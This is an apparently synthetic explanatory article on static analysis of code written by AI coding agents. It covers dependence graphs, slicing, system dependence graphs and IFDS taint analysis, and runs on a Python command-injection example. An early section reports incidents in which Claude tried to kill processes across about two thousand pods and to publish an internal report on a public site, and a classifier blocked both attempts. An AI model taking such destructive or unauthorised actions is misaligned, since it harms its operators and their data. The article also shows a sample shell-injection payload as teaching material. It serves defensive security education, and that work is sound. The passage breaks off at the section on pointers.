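# Static analysis as a check on code written by AI coding agents: dependence graphs, slicing and code property graphs

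## What does it mean to check an agent's code before it runs?

Static analysis means examining a program's text or structure without running it. Møller and Schwartzbach (2025), in *Static Program Analysis*, trace it to the early 1960s, when compilers began to use it to produce efficient code. It was later used to find bugs and security holes, and more recently to screen code written by AI coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests its own code with little or no human approval at each step. Agents produce code faster than people can read it, so a check that needs no human reader is attractive. How far to trust such a check depends on what it looks for and when it happens.

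Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a typical example. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, acts, verifies the result and repeats. If a user asks it to fix some failing tests, the agent might run the tests, read the errors, find the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. A single task can chain dozens of actions, and the agent can use any command that its user could type into the terminal. The agent therefore runs its code as a normal part of writing it, and a reviewer can check the code before it runs only if somebody adds a step for that.

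GitHub, a site where many teams keep their code, offers a Copilot cloud agent that works while the user is away. The user assigns a task, and the agent edits the code on a branch, which is a parallel copy of the project. It runs tests in a temporary environment and can then open a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main code. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* gives a limit of 59 minutes per session.

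### Three moments for a check

A check could stop bad code before the agent runs it, before a team merges it, or before the software is deployed. A check that works at one of these stages may be useless at another.

Checking code before it ran used to be a person's job. Claude Code would stop and ask for permission, and users approved 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests were probably harmless. But Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, here a second language model that reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product, and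 the testers were not working on their own projects, so the exact gap should be treated with some caution, but the error would have to be enormous for people to have done as well as the classifier.

Anthropic made the classifier the default on most of its subscription plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic does not present the classifier as a guarantee, and its *Permission modes* advises against using it to replace review of sensitive operations.

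This classifier uses a model to judge an action and does not analyse the structure of a program. The difference matters when the action is a command like `python cleanup.py`, which looks harmless even if the file it runs is not. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands. These permissions often cover a whole interpreter such as Python, which in practice allows anything. To catch a bad script before it runs, a check has to read the script, and it has to do so quickly because the agent is waiting.

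There is more time to check code before a merge. The Copilot agent can push changes only to its own branch, so its work stops at the pull request before reaching the main code. Code may still run before anyone has read it, because many projects have workflows, scripts that start automatically when a change arrives. Some workflows have access to passwords and other secrets. By default, GitHub doesn't run workflows on the agent's pull requests until a person approves. It warns that lifting this restriction may let unreviewed code gain write access to the project or reach its secrets.

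The last opportunity to check the code comes just before deployment exposes it to users and attackers. By then the program is complete, so an analyser can follow data between parts that different agents wrote at different times, which a check of any single change might miss. But a check at this point is too late to stop a script from wiping the wrong directory during development.

### Honest flaws and harmful actions

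Code can be unsafe in two ways. It may do its job but contain an accidental flaw that an attacker could later exploit. Or the code's own action may be harmful, in which case it does damage as soon as it runs, even without an attacker.

GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents warns users both that generated code may contain vulnerabilities and that a suggested command may delete files or format a hard drive. Anthropic has seen examples of the second problem. In one long session inside the company, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier stopped both. Neither case involved a vulnerability,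 and the commands would have done harm by working exactly as written.

Much of security analysis is designed to find unintentional flaws. It checks whether data that an outsider controls can reach an operation where it does damage. This kind of check would miss a script that deletes a directory whose name is written in the script, because no outsider's data is involved. An analyser can still have a rule against deleting directories, but many legitimate scripts delete directories, and the program's text may not show whether this one should.

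### An example program

The following Python program contains an unintentional flaw. An agent might write a program like this when asked for a way to download a folder as an archive. The listing omits the imports, the setup of the logger and the user account, and the reply to the browser.

```python
 1  def run(cmd):
 2      subprocess.run(cmd, shell=True)
 3  def make_cmd(name):
 4      return "tar czf /tmp/out.tgz /data/" + name
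 5  def export():
 6      name = request.args["name"]
 7      log.info("export requested")
 8      cmd = make_cmd(name)
 9      if user.is_admin:
10          run(cmd)
11  def nightly():
12      run(make_cmd("all"))
```

The function `export()` is a web handler, so it runs when a browser requests a certain address. It takes a folder name from that address, writes a line to the log, builds a command that packs the folder into an archive, and runs the command if the user is an administrator. `nightly()` packs the folder `all` in the same way every night. Both execute their commands through `run()`, a small wrapper that passes text to the operating system's shell.

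The danger is that a shell treats a semicolon as the end of one command and the start of another. If the name in the address is `reports`, the program packs a folder. If the name is `x; rm -rf /data`, the shell tries to pack a folder called `x` and then deletes everything under `/data`. An attacker can put any command after the semicolon.

The administrator test on line 9 gives less protection than it seems to. The name comes from the web address, so an attacker can send an administrator a link, and one click by a logged-in administrator may be enough to run the attacker's command. Besides, permission to export folders was never meant to let anyone run arbitrary commands on the server.

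`nightly()` is safe from this attack because nobody outside the program chooses the word `all`. But both functions use line 2, where the damage happens. A text search for `shell=True` finds that line but can't separate the dangerous use from the harmless one. To separate them, an analyser has to trace where the text in the command came from.

### Sources, sinks and sanitizers

In security analysis, a source is a place where untrusted data enters a program. A sink is an operation that is dangerous if such data reaches it, and a sanitizer is a step that makes the data safe. In the example, the source is `request.args["name"]` on line 6, the sink is the call on line 2, and there is no sanitizer. Taint analysis checks whether data from a source can reach a sink without passing through a sanitizer.

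The word "taint" covers values derived from untrusted data as well as exact copies of it. GitHub's *About data flow analysis*, part of the documentation for the company's static analyser CodeQL, illustrates this with the assignment `y = x + 1`. If `x` is untrusted, an analysis that follows only unchanged values stops at `y`, whereas taint tracking continues because `y` derives from `x`. The example program needs taint tracking because line 4 builds a longer text containing the name, and the shell receives that text.

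An analyser needs definitions of what counts as a source or a sink. CodeQL comes with many of these definitions. GitHub's *Analyzing data flow in Python* lists remote network input and the execution of operating-system commands among them. Semgrep, another analyser, also builds its taint rules from sources and sinks. This kind of analysis misses any source that nobody has declared, however dangerous it is.

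The flaw in `export()` is a well-known type, listed as CWE-78 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard numbered list of types of software weakness. The CodeQL rule for it, described in GitHub's *Uncontrolled command line*, has a severity score of 9.8. GitHub prefers to let the user choose from a fixed list of commands, so that no outside text reaches the shell. Another remedy is to call Python's `shlex.quote()` on the name, which makes the shell treat the whole name as one harmless word. GitHub's *Module UnsafeShellCommandConstruction* counts this call as a sanitizer.

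However, a sanitizer protects only against a particular danger. With `shlex.quote()`, an attacker can no longer add a command to the example, but the name `../etc` still passes through unchanged, and the program then archives the server's configuration directory. An analyser may therefore correctly mark the data as safe for the shell while the program remains unsafe.

### Static and dynamic analysis

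Dynamic analysis runs a program and observes what happens. Testing is its most familiar form, and coding agents do a lot of it, but each test covers only the input it uses. Tests of `export()` with the name `reports` and a hundred other ordinary names all pass, and the flaw shows up only when someone tries a name containing a semicolon. Møller and Schwartzbach give a short C program full of memory errors, none of which occurs unless the program starts with exactly 42 arguments. Static analysis can, in principle, cover all possible runs at once, but it has to approximate because no analyser can answer every question about every program correctly.

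Static analysers usually start by turning the program's text into a syntax tree, which records how its parts nest. In the tree for the example, the call `run(cmd)` on line 10 sits inside an `if` statement, which sits inside the function `export()`. The tree is enough to find every call to a given function, but it does not directly represent the order in which the code runs.

To find the order in which a program's statements can run, analysers build a control-flow graph. Each statement is a node, and an arrow leads from it to every statement that can run next. In `export()` the arrows go from line 6 to 7, then to 8 and 9. Two arrows leave line 9, one to line 10 and from there to the end of the function, and the other straight to the end. Only one of these two paths runs the command on line 10. The graph shows that line 10 can run after line 6, but not whether the name read on line 6 affects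 the command. The log message on line 7, for example, also comes before the command but has no effect on it.

### How to score an analyser

An analysis is sound if it never misses a behaviour of the kind it looks for, though it may raise false alarms. A sound analysis for command injection must report `export()`, and it is still sound if it also reports `nightly()`. Møller and Schwartzbach point out that people who build testing tools use the word the other way round, calling a tool sound if every error it reports is genuine, even if it misses others. They add that modern analysers for real programming languages often give up soundness to be faster and more precise.

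For tools that are not sound, the useful measures are recall, the share of flawed programs that a tool flags, and precision, the share of flagged programs that are flawed. Suppose that agents write 100 programs and 20 of them have a flaw. An analyser flags 25 programs, of which 15 are flawed. Its recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and its precision is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Neither figure means much alone, since an analyser that flags all 100 programs has 100% recall but only 20% precision.

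The two kinds of error have different consequences. Each of the five missed programs goes forward, apparently sound. Each of the ten false alarms wastes someone's time or leads an agent to repair code that was fine. Møller and Schwartzbach think nobody will use a bug finder that raises many false alarms or is too slow for real development work.

### GitHub's check on agent code

A gate is a check that code must pass before anyone runs, merges or deploys it. GitHub has the closest thing to a gate in wide use for agents. Since October 2025, it has automatically run CodeQL on new code from its Copilot agent. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality*, two narrower checks run alongside CodeQL. One compares newly added libraries with a database of known vulnerabilities, and the other looks for passwords and access keys left in the code. A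 language model also reviews the change for quality. The findings go back to the agent, which tries to fix the problems before it finishes the pull request and then summarises what it did.

In June 2026 GitHub extended the security checks to agents from other companies, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex. According to GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents*, the programme has prevented "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities" since it started. This is some evidence that the checks find real problems, but weak evidence of how well they work. The announcement doesn't include the number of changes GitHub scanned or the number of flaws the checks missed, and its total combines leaked passwords with faulty code.

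The checks are free and on by default, but a project's administrators can switch them off individually. One reason to do so is that CodeQL may take a long time on a particular project, according to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools*. Elsewhere, GitHub mentions conflicts with other security products. In April 2026, GitHub began running the tools in parallel, which cut validation time by 20%, according to its *Copilot cloud agent’s validation tools are now 20% faster*.

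GitHub's check happens before a merge. By the time the agent has finished its pull request, it may well have run the code several times in its own tests. During those runs, the temporary, firewalled environment, not CodeQL, protects the outside world. GitHub promises that the agent will try to fix any problems the check finds, but does not promise to block a change whose problems remain. The user decides whether to merge, and GitHub tells the user to review all of the agent's output thoroughly first.

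## How does a dependence graph show what can affect a dangerous statement?

A control-flow graph gives the order of the statements in `export()`, but not which of them affect the command. A program dependence graph (PDG) drops most of the order and instead links each statement to the statements whose values it uses and those that decide whether it runs.

Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren designed the graph for compilers in *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization* (1987). Compilers use it to work out which statements can safely swap places or run at the same time. Lines 7 and 8 of the example, for instance, could swap places because neither depends on the other. In a security check, the same links show what could influence a dangerous statement.

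An analysis of `export()` alone doesn't cover the code inside `make_cmd()` or `run()`, so we assume for now that `make_cmd(name)` returns text that depends on `name`, and that `run(cmd)` on line 10 is the dangerous statement.

### Data dependence

A definition of a variable is a statement that gives it a value. A definition reaches another statement if some path through the control-flow graph leads from one to the other without a new definition of the same variable on the way. Sridharan, Fink and Bodík (2007), in *Thin Slicing*, give three conditions for a statement *s* to be data dependent on a statement *t*:

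1. *s* can read some storage location *l*.
2. *t* can write to *l*.
3. Some path in the control-flow graph leads from *t* to *s* without redefining *l*.

This means *s* may use a value that *t* produced. Line 6 defines `name`, line 7 doesn't change it, and line 8 reads it, so line 8 is data dependent on line 6. Line 10 is likewise data dependent on line 8, through `cmd`.

Suppose someone inserts `name = "all"` just before line 8. The new definition blocks the only path from line 6, which removes the dependence and the attacker's way in. If the inserted line is inside an `if` statement, one path still bypasses it, so the dependence remains, even if the program could never take that path in practice.

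Ferrante and colleagues also have to approximate, and they do so by including every dependence that might exist. Their basic method treats a change to one element of an array as a change to the whole array. Applied to a Python dictionary, the same rule would link a write to `options["colour"]` with a later read of `options["command"]`. Pointers, variables that hold the address of other data, can make the approximation even less precise. Ferrante and colleagues warn that a pointer in a language like C may refer to anything, and in the worst case an analyser has to assume that any write through a pointer could change any object.

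### Control dependence

Line 10 uses no value from line 9, but the administrator test on line 9 decides whether line 10 runs. To define this relation, Ferrante and colleagues add a START node and a STOP node to the control-flow graph. A node *W* post-dominates a different node *V* if every path from *V* to STOP goes through *W*. A node *Y* is then control dependent on a node *X* if:

1. some path leads from *X* to *Y* on which *Y* post-dominates every node in between, and
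2. *Y* does not post-dominate *X*.

So *X* is a fork in the program. One way out of it always leads to *Y*, and the other may avoid *Y*.

One arrow from line 9 leads directly to line 10, which meets the first condition. The other goes straight to STOP, which meets the second. Line 10 is therefore control dependent on line 9. Line 9 is not control dependent on line 8, because the program always continues from line 8 to line 9.

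In this function, the indentation also shows that the call depends on the test, but indentation doesn't always show such dependences. If a programmer wrote `if not user.is_admin: return` and put `run(cmd)` on the next line without indenting it, the call would no longer be inside the `if` statement. The test would still determine whether the call runs, so the call would still depend on it under the definition above.

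Possible errors add control dependences to the graph. If the log message on line 7 can fail and stop the function, line 10 runs only if line 7 succeeds, so strictly speaking line 10 is control dependent on line 7. Sridharan and colleagues found that Java programs have a huge number of control dependences, partly for this reason. An analyser that ignores such failures produces a much simpler graph.

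### The graph of `export()`

To find all the control dependences at once, Ferrante and colleagues arrange the nodes in a tree where each node's parent is the nearest node that post-dominates it. In `export()`, the parent of line 6 is line 7, the parent of line 7 is line 8, and the parent of line 8 is line 9. The parent of both line 9 and line 10 is STOP. An extra node, ENTRY, stands for whatever causes the function to run. It has arrows to START and STOP, and its parent in the tree is also STOP.

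The algorithm then looks at each arrow from a node *A* to a node *B* in the control-flow graph where *B* does not post-dominate *A*. It climbs the tree from *B* to the parent of *A* and marks every node before that parent as control dependent on *A*. Only two arrows in `export()` qualify. For the arrow from line 9 to line 10, the algorithm marks line 10. For the arrow from ENTRY to START, it marks lines 6 to 9. In the worst case, the work grows with the square of the number of nodes, though the inventors did not expect real programs to come near that.

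Adding the two data dependences completes the graph:

| From | To | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENTRY | 6, 7, 8 and 9 | control | these lines run whenever the function does |
| 9 | 10 | control | the test decides whether the command runs |
| 6 | 8 | data | line 8 uses `name` |
| 8 | 10 | data | line 10 uses `cmd` |

No edges lead out of line 7. The graph no longer records that the log message comes before the command, but this matters little. *On the Adequacy of Program Dependence Graphs for Representing Programs* proves that two programs with dependence graphs of the same form are equivalent in behaviour.

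### Weiser's slices

A slice is the part of a program that can affect a chosen point, or that the chosen point can affect. The idea is older than the PDG and comes from debugging. The computer scientist Mark Weiser found evidence that programmers looking for a bug mentally discard unrelated code. *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1981) proposed doing this automatically.

Weiser defines a slice in terms of a slicing criterion ⟨*i*, *V*⟩, where *i* is a statement and *V* is a set of variables. A slice is a program made by deleting zero or more statements from the original. Whenever the original program halts, the variables in *V* must have the same values just before statement *i* runs in both programs. The whole program is always a slice of itself, so the aim is to find a small one.

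No algorithm can find the smallest slice of every program. Weiser (1984), in the journal version of *Program Slicing*, proves this with a program that runs some arbitrary code and then sets `X` to 1. If the arbitrary code never finishes, the assignment never runs and the smallest slice can omit it. An algorithm that always found the smallest slice could therefore be used to determine whether any piece of code finishes, which is known to be impossible.

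Weiser settled for an approximation that works backwards from the criterion. Let REF(*n*) be the variables that statement *n* reads and DEF(*n*) those that it changes. R(*n*) is the set of variables that matter just before *n* runs. At the criterion, R(*i*) contains *V*. For a statement *n* followed by a statement *m*:

- if *n* changes a variable in R(*m*), then R(*n*) = (R(*m*) − DEF(*n*)) ∪ REF(*n*);
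- otherwise R(*n*) = R(*m*).

If several statements can follow *n*, the method combines their sets. A statement goes into the slice if it changes a variable that matters immediately afterwards.

Slicing on the criterion ⟨10, {`cmd`}⟩ works backward from line 10. The relevant variable just before lines 10 and 9 is `cmd`. Line 8 sets `cmd` from `name`, so line 8 is in the slice, and before it the relevant variable is `name`. Line 7 is not in the slice because it does not change `name`. Line 6 is in the slice because it sets `name`.

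These rules miss branches, because a branch changes no variable. If a program sets `Z` to 1 or 2 depending on `X`, the test of `X` affects `Z`. The method therefore adds every branch that decides whether a statement already in the slice runs. It then works backwards from the variables those branches read, and repeats both steps until there is nothing new to add. For a control-flow graph with *n* nodes and *e* edges, the method takes time at most proportional to *n e* log *e*.

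In `export()` this changes nothing, because lines 6 and 8 run whether or not the user is an administrator. Weiser's equations leave out the administrator test because it doesn't affect the value of `cmd` before line 10. But a security reviewer would also want to know under what conditions the command runs.

### The backward slice from `run(cmd)`

Slicing on a dependence graph starts from the statement rather than the value of a variable. Ottenstein and Ottenstein (1984), in *The Program Dependence Graph in a Software Development Environment*, showed that the slice is then everything reached by following the edges backwards from that statement. Once the graph exists, this takes time proportional to the amount of information in the slice.

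From line 10, one edge leads back to line 9 and another to line 8. From line 8, an edge leads back to line 6. All the remaining edges lead to ENTRY, and the result is:

```python
 5  def export():
 6      name = request.args["name"]
 8      cmd = make_cmd(name)
 9      if user.is_admin:
10          run(cmd)
```

The log message has gone and the administrator test has stayed.

However, the analyser can leave line 7 out of the slice only if it has information about what `log.info()` does. When a called function's code is unavailable, Weiser assumes that the function may read and change every external variable, which here includes `user`. An analyser that makes this assumption would add an edge from line 7 to line 9, which would put the log message back in the slice.

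A slice sometimes needs a statement that looks irrelevant. In an example from Ottenstein and Ottenstein, a program reads a value from a file and never uses it. Their slice keeps the read because it moves the program's position in the file, which changes what the next read returns. Weiser's slices could miss such a read.

### Forward slices

A forward slice contains everything that a chosen statement can affect, and is found by following the same edges forwards. Gallagher and Binkley, in *Program Slicing*, describe its use in testing to show which parts of a program a change might have affected. A security check would naturally start at the source. The edges lead from line 6 to line 8 and then to line 10, so the forward slice from line 6 is lines 6, 8 and 10.

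The backward slice from the sink contains lines 6, 8, 9 and 10, plus the function's header. The attacker's text reaches the command through lines 6, 8 and 10, which are in both slices. The administrator test is not among them, because the attacker's text doesn't affect it.

If line 8 were `cmd = make_cmd("all")`, the forward slice from line 6 would contain only line 6, and the backward slice from line 10 would not contain line 6, so the two slices would not overlap. As long as the graph contains every real dependence, an empty intersection means that the source cannot affect the sink.

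### Why slices are often large

Five lines are easy to check, but slices of real programs are much bigger. *An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007) covers every possible slice of 43 programs of up to 136,000 lines. Even with the most precise of three algorithms, the average slice contained just under a third of the program. For the largest program, a third would be about 45,000 lines, too many to read to check one statement. Large slices are also a problem for automatic checks, because if a third of the program can affect a sink, that third will contain many sources that pose no danger.

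These slices cross function boundaries. An algorithm that doesn't distinguish between different calls to the same function produces slices that are 50% larger, according to the same study.

The average size of a slice varies widely between programs. In Gallagher and Binkley's *Stop-List Slicing*, the average slice covers 11% of the dependence graph for a program called `acct`, but 73% for `cvs` and 80% for `go`.

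One reason slices grow large is that a statement joins the slice if it might affect anything already there, however slightly, and then adds everything that might affect it. Another is that groups of statements, called clusters, often depend on each other in a circle, so a slice that includes one statement in a cluster must include all the others. Gallagher and Binkley's *Program Slicing* reports that 30 of 45 programs had a cluster of at least 20% of their code, and in one program a single cluster held 94%. *Coherent Clusters in Source Code*, by Islam, Krinke and colleagues, uses a stricter definition, in which all the statements in a cluster must depend on the same statements and affect the same ones. It still reports clusters of at least 10% of the program in 23 of 30 programs.

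*Stop-List Slicing* shrinks slices by ignoring assignments to variables that the reader finds uninteresting, such as counters. Ignoring simple assignments to every variable cut the average slice by 34%. A more realistic list of ignored variables, tested on one program, cut it by 25%. Smaller slices may help someone understand a program, but ignoring variables is risky when looking for attacks, since an attacker's text could pass through a variable on the list.

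### Thin slicing

Sridharan and colleagues argue that slices are large mainly because slicing defines relevance too broadly. A thin slice keeps only producers, the statements that help compute a value or copy it to the chosen statement. It leaves out explainers, which show why the producers affect the chosen statement.

Some explainers are control dependences, so the thin slice from line 10 of the example contains lines 6, 8 and 10 but not the administrator test. Other explainers concern objects that have more than one name. Suppose a program stores the attacker's text with `job.cmd = cmd` and later calls `run(task.cmd)`, where `job` and `task` are two names for the same object. The thin slice contains the assignment to `job.cmd` and the origin of the text, but not the statements that made `job` and `task` refer to the same object. A user who needs those statements can ask for further thin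 slices, and enough of them together make up the traditional slice.

Sridharan and colleagues tested thin slicing on Java programs with bugs that other researchers had planted. They simulated a programmer who starts at the failure and inspects the nearest statements first. For 13 bugs, this programmer had to inspect 579 statements with traditional slices and 173 with thin ones. Neither kind of slice helped with six other bugs. Five of those were in a complicated hash function, where almost every statement contributes to the result.

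A second test involved working out why certain type conversions could never fail. Thin slices reduced the number of statements to read by a factor of 9.4. But four conversions in one program, `javac`, account for most of this difference, and without them the factor is about 3. The study also relied on simulated users, and the few control dependences that each task needed were picked out by hand. A threefold reduction seems a fair summary for tasks of this kind.

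The results also depended heavily on pointer analysis, which identifies names that may refer to the same object. With a less precise treatment of containers such as lists, the simulated programmer had to inspect up to 17 times as many statements in a thin slice. In *An empirical study of static program slice size*, such preliminary analyses had far less influence than the treatment of calls. The findings don't necessarily conflict, because that study counted all the statements in a traditional slice, while the thin-slicing study counted how many a person would inspect before finding the answer.

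Thin slices suit the search for injected commands because they follow the attacker's text. But they leave out checks that can make a program safe. Suppose the programmer removes the flaw by adding `if name not in FOLDERS: return` after line 6, where `FOLDERS` is a fixed list of harmless names. The traditional slice from line 10 now includes the check, but the thin slice does not change. A tool that follows only the data would raise a false alarm here unless it handled such checks separately.

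### A possible effect may be harmless

A slice is more useful for ruling out an effect than for proving one. It may include a statement because of a path the program never takes. Weiser also constructed a small loop in which the method keeps an assignment that can't change the output on any path.

A real effect may also be harmless. In this variant of the example, the attacker's text decides which command runs:

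```python
if name == "reports":
    cmd = "tar czf /tmp/out.tgz /data/reports"
else:
    cmd = "tar czf /tmp/out.tgz /data/all"
```

The line that reads `name` belongs in the backward slice from `run(cmd)`, but all the attacker can do is choose between two fixed commands.

A slice also does not distinguish a flaw from its repair. Adding the sanitizer `shlex.quote()` to line 8 leaves the same lines in the slice, because the graph represents the call as one more operation between the source and the sink.

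A short backward slice doesn't show that a statement is safe. The slice from a line that deletes `/data` may contain only that line and its function's header.

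## How is dangerous data followed from one function to another?

The dependence graph of `export()` has a path from line 6 through line 8 to line 10 only because we assumed that `make_cmd(name)` returns text that depends on `name`. The graph also stops at line 10, although the shell starts on line 2, inside `run()`. To avoid that assumption and follow the data into `run()`, an analyser has to join the graphs of different functions.

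An analyser can follow data between functions by drawing an edge from every argument to the parameter that receives it, and from every returned value to every call of that function, but some of the resulting paths are impossible. The edges correctly take the attacker's text from line 8 into `make_cmd()` and back to line 8. But `nightly()` also calls `make_cmd()`, so another edge leads from the `return` on line 4 to line 12. An analyser that follows every edge will report that the attacker's text can enter `make_cmd()` from `export()` and return to `nightly()`, which can't happen because a function always returns to the call it came from.

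Here the mistake adds a false alarm about `nightly()` to a correct one about `export()`. It can also cause an alarm about a program with no flaw. Suppose someone deletes lines 9 and 10, so that `export()` builds a command but never runs it. Untrusted text can no longer reach the shell, but the edges still lead from line 6 through `make_cmd()` to line 12, and from there to line 2. The problem gets worse as a function gains callers. If 200 places in a project call the same helper for joining text, a single call with untrusted data makes all 200 results look untrusted.

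An analysis that avoids this by keeping different calls to the same function apart is context-sensitive.

### The system dependence graph

*Interprocedural Slicing Using Dependence Graphs* (Horwitz, Reps and Binkley, 1990) presents an efficient way to do this. Weiser's method for slicing across functions has the fault just described. On a small program that adds the numbers from 1 to 10, its slice for the counter keeps the whole program, including the running total, which doesn't affect the counter.

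Their system dependence graph (SDG) consists of the dependence graphs of all the program's functions, joined at their calls. Each call has a node for every value that goes into the function and every value that comes out, and the function has matching nodes on its side. Four kinds of edge deal with calls:

- A call edge leads from the call to the start of the function.
- A parameter-in edge leads from an argument to the parameter that receives it.
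- A parameter-out edge leads from a value that the function hands back to the place in the caller that receives it.
- A summary edge leads from an argument straight to a result of the same call, if the first can affect the second.

The summary edge lets an analyser step over a call without going inside. In the example, the edges that carry data are:

| Call | Parameter-in | Parameter-out | Summary |
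|---|---|---|---|
| `make_cmd(name)`, line 8 | `name` to the parameter on line 3 | text from line 4 to `cmd` | `name` to `cmd` |
| `make_cmd("all")`, line 12 | `"all"` to the parameter on line 3 | text from line 4 to the result on line 12 | `"all"` to the result |
| `run(cmd)`, line 10 | `cmd` to the parameter on line 1 | none | none |
| `run(...)`, line 12 | the command to the parameter on line 1 | none | none |

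The analyser starts finding summary edges by looking inside single functions. A backward slice from the text that `make_cmd()` returns reaches the parameter `name`, so every call to `make_cmd()` gets a summary edge from its argument to its result. A new summary edge may complete a path through the calling function, in which case calls to that function also get summary edges. The analyser repeats this until no new edges appear. Copying the function's graph for each call would be simpler, but a function that calls itself would require endless copies.

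*EvilCoder* (Pewny and Holz, 2016) used a rougher method to make Joern, an open-source analyser, track data flow between functions. It analysed each function before its callers, so that the function's effects on its parameters were known by the time the analysis reached the call. Where functions called each other in a circle, it broke the circle at the function with the fewest calls.

Building the SDG takes polynomial time, at least if no two names refer to the same data. The analyser builds it once, and each slice then takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

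### Slicing in two phases

A backward slice on the SDG starts from a chosen node and has two phases. Phase 1 follows edges backwards but ignores parameter-out edges. It can climb from a function to its callers, and it uses summary edges to get past other calls without entering the called functions. Phase 2 starts from everything phase 1 found and ignores parameter-in and call edges, so it can go down into called functions but can't climb out of them.

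On line 12, `nightly()` passes a command to `run()`. Phase 1 traces that command back to the result of `make_cmd("all")`, and then over the summary edge to the string `"all"`. It also marks the start of `nightly()` on line 11, and ends there because nothing in the listing calls `nightly()`.

Phase 2 goes back from the result of `make_cmd("all")` along the parameter-out edge to line 4, and from there to the parameter on line 3. Parameter-in edges lead to this parameter from lines 8 and 12. Phase 2 follows neither, so it never enters `export()`. The finished slice contains lines 3, 4, 11 and 12. Line 6 is absent, so the attacker's text can't affect this command. A slice that followed every edge would also have included lines 5, 6 and 8.

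A backward slice from line 2 is less informative. Phase 1 correctly goes up to both callers of `run()`, and the resulting slice is the whole program except the log message. The slice confirms that the source may affect the sink, but it doesn't separate the dangerous caller from the harmless one because it includes both.

A forward slice from line 6 does separate them. The order is reversed, so phase 1 can return to callers and phase 2 can enter called functions. Phase 1 marks lines 6, 8 and 10, crossing `make_cmd()` along its summary edge. Phase 2 enters `make_cmd()` and `run()` and adds lines 1 to 4. The slice contains the sink on line 2 but nothing from `nightly()`.

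### Calls and returns as brackets

Matching returns to calls resembles matching brackets in a formula. Reps, in *Program Analysis via Graph Reachability*, uses this to restate the problem. Give each call a number *i*, and label the edge into the function (ᵢ and the edge back to the caller )ᵢ. Every other edge gets the label *e*. A path is matched, or realizable, if its labels fit these rules, where ε is the empty path:

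```
matched    →  matched matched     |  (i matched )i  |  e  |  ε
realizable →  matched realizable  |  (i realizable  |  ε
```

Let calls 1 and 2 be the calls to `make_cmd()` on lines 8 and 12, and calls 3 and 4 the calls to `run()` on lines 10 and 12. With each *e* left out, the real attack has the labels (₁ )₁ (₃. The first two brackets match. The third stays open because the program is still inside `run()` when it reaches the shell, and the second rule allows that. The false flow into `nightly()` has the labels (₁ )₂ (₄, and no rule allows )₂ to close (₁.

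Rules of this form are a context-free grammar, the usual way of defining the syntax of a programming language, so the task is known as context-free-language reachability. An algorithm can solve it in time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes, while a search that ignores the brackets takes time proportional to the size of the graph. The faster search still finds every realizable path, but it also finds some that aren't realizable. A tool can therefore ignore the brackets to save time, with more false alarms but no more missed flaws.

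A path with matching brackets can still be impossible, because it may take one branch that requires an administrator and another that requires an ordinary user. No algorithm can recognise every impossible path.

### Taint analysis in the IFDS framework

Many analyses besides slicing need to match calls with returns. *Precise Interprocedural Dataflow Analysis via Graph Reachability* (Reps, Horwitz and Sagiv, 1995) gives one algorithm for a large class of them, which it names interprocedural, finite, distributive, subset (IFDS) problems. Solving an IFDS problem means finding which facts from a finite set *D* may hold at each point in the program. In taint analysis, one such fact would be that `cmd` contains untrusted data.

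Each statement has a function *f* that turns the set of facts before it into the set of facts after it. The function has to be distributive:

*f*(*A* ∪ *B*) = *f*(*A*) ∪ *f*(*B*)

This lets the analyser deal with one fact at a time and combine the results. Ordinary taint rules meet the condition because joined text is untrusted if either part is. A rule that made a result untrusted only when both inputs were untrusted would not meet it, because neither fact alone would have any effect.

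A source creates untrusted data where there was none, so the framework adds a fact 0 that always holds. Statements then become small sets of arrows between facts:

| Statement | Arrows to the variable on the left |
|---|---|
| `name = request.args["name"]` | from 0 |
| `text = prefix + name` | from `prefix` and from `name` |
| `name = shlex.quote(name)` | none |
| `name = "all"` | none |

Facts about other variables pass through unchanged. The third row treats `shlex.quote()` as a sanitizer for the shell.

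The analyser joins the control-flow graphs of all functions and makes a copy of each node for every fact, plus one for 0. Reps and colleagues prove that a fact *d* belongs to the solution at node *n* exactly when a realizable path leads from the copy for 0 at the program's start to the copy for *d* at *n*. Taint analysis therefore becomes a search for paths whose calls and returns match like brackets. Every path begins at the program's start, so it can enter a helper function, pick up untrusted data from a source there and return to the right caller.

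The algorithm records which facts at the end of a function follow from which facts at its start, so it doesn't have to analyse the function again for each call. For `make_cmd()`, an untrusted `name` at the start leads to an untrusted result. `export()` calls it with an untrusted `name`, so it gets an untrusted command back. The call from `nightly()` starts with only the fact 0, from which no path leads to an untrusted result, so its command stays clean.

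The running time is O(*ED*³), where *E* is the number of edges in the joined control-flow graphs and *D* is now the number of facts. Each edge turns into at most about *D*² arrows. Within a function, the algorithm may have to follow those arrows once for each fact that can hold at the function's start, which gives the third factor of *D*. Without bracket matching the bound is O(*ED*²), so context sensitivity multiplies the bound by at most *D*. Most of those arrows are unnecessary for real statements, which usually involve only one or two variables.

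Reps and colleagues tried the algorithm on four C programs of about 900 to 2,400 lines. They looked for variables that a program might use before giving them a value, a problem that spreads through assignments much as taint does. *D* was between 70 and 142, but the context-sensitive search took only 1.3 to 3.4 times as long as one that followed every path.

In one of the programs, it cut the reports from 127 to 11. In the other three, it cut them by only 1%, 7% and 10%. The extra time still seems worthwhile for the chance of removing nine tenths of the reports. The tests left out pointers, which would have complicated the analysis.

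### Pointers

A function can pass data to its caller without returning anything:

```python
def fill(job, name):
    job.cmd = make_cmd(name)
```

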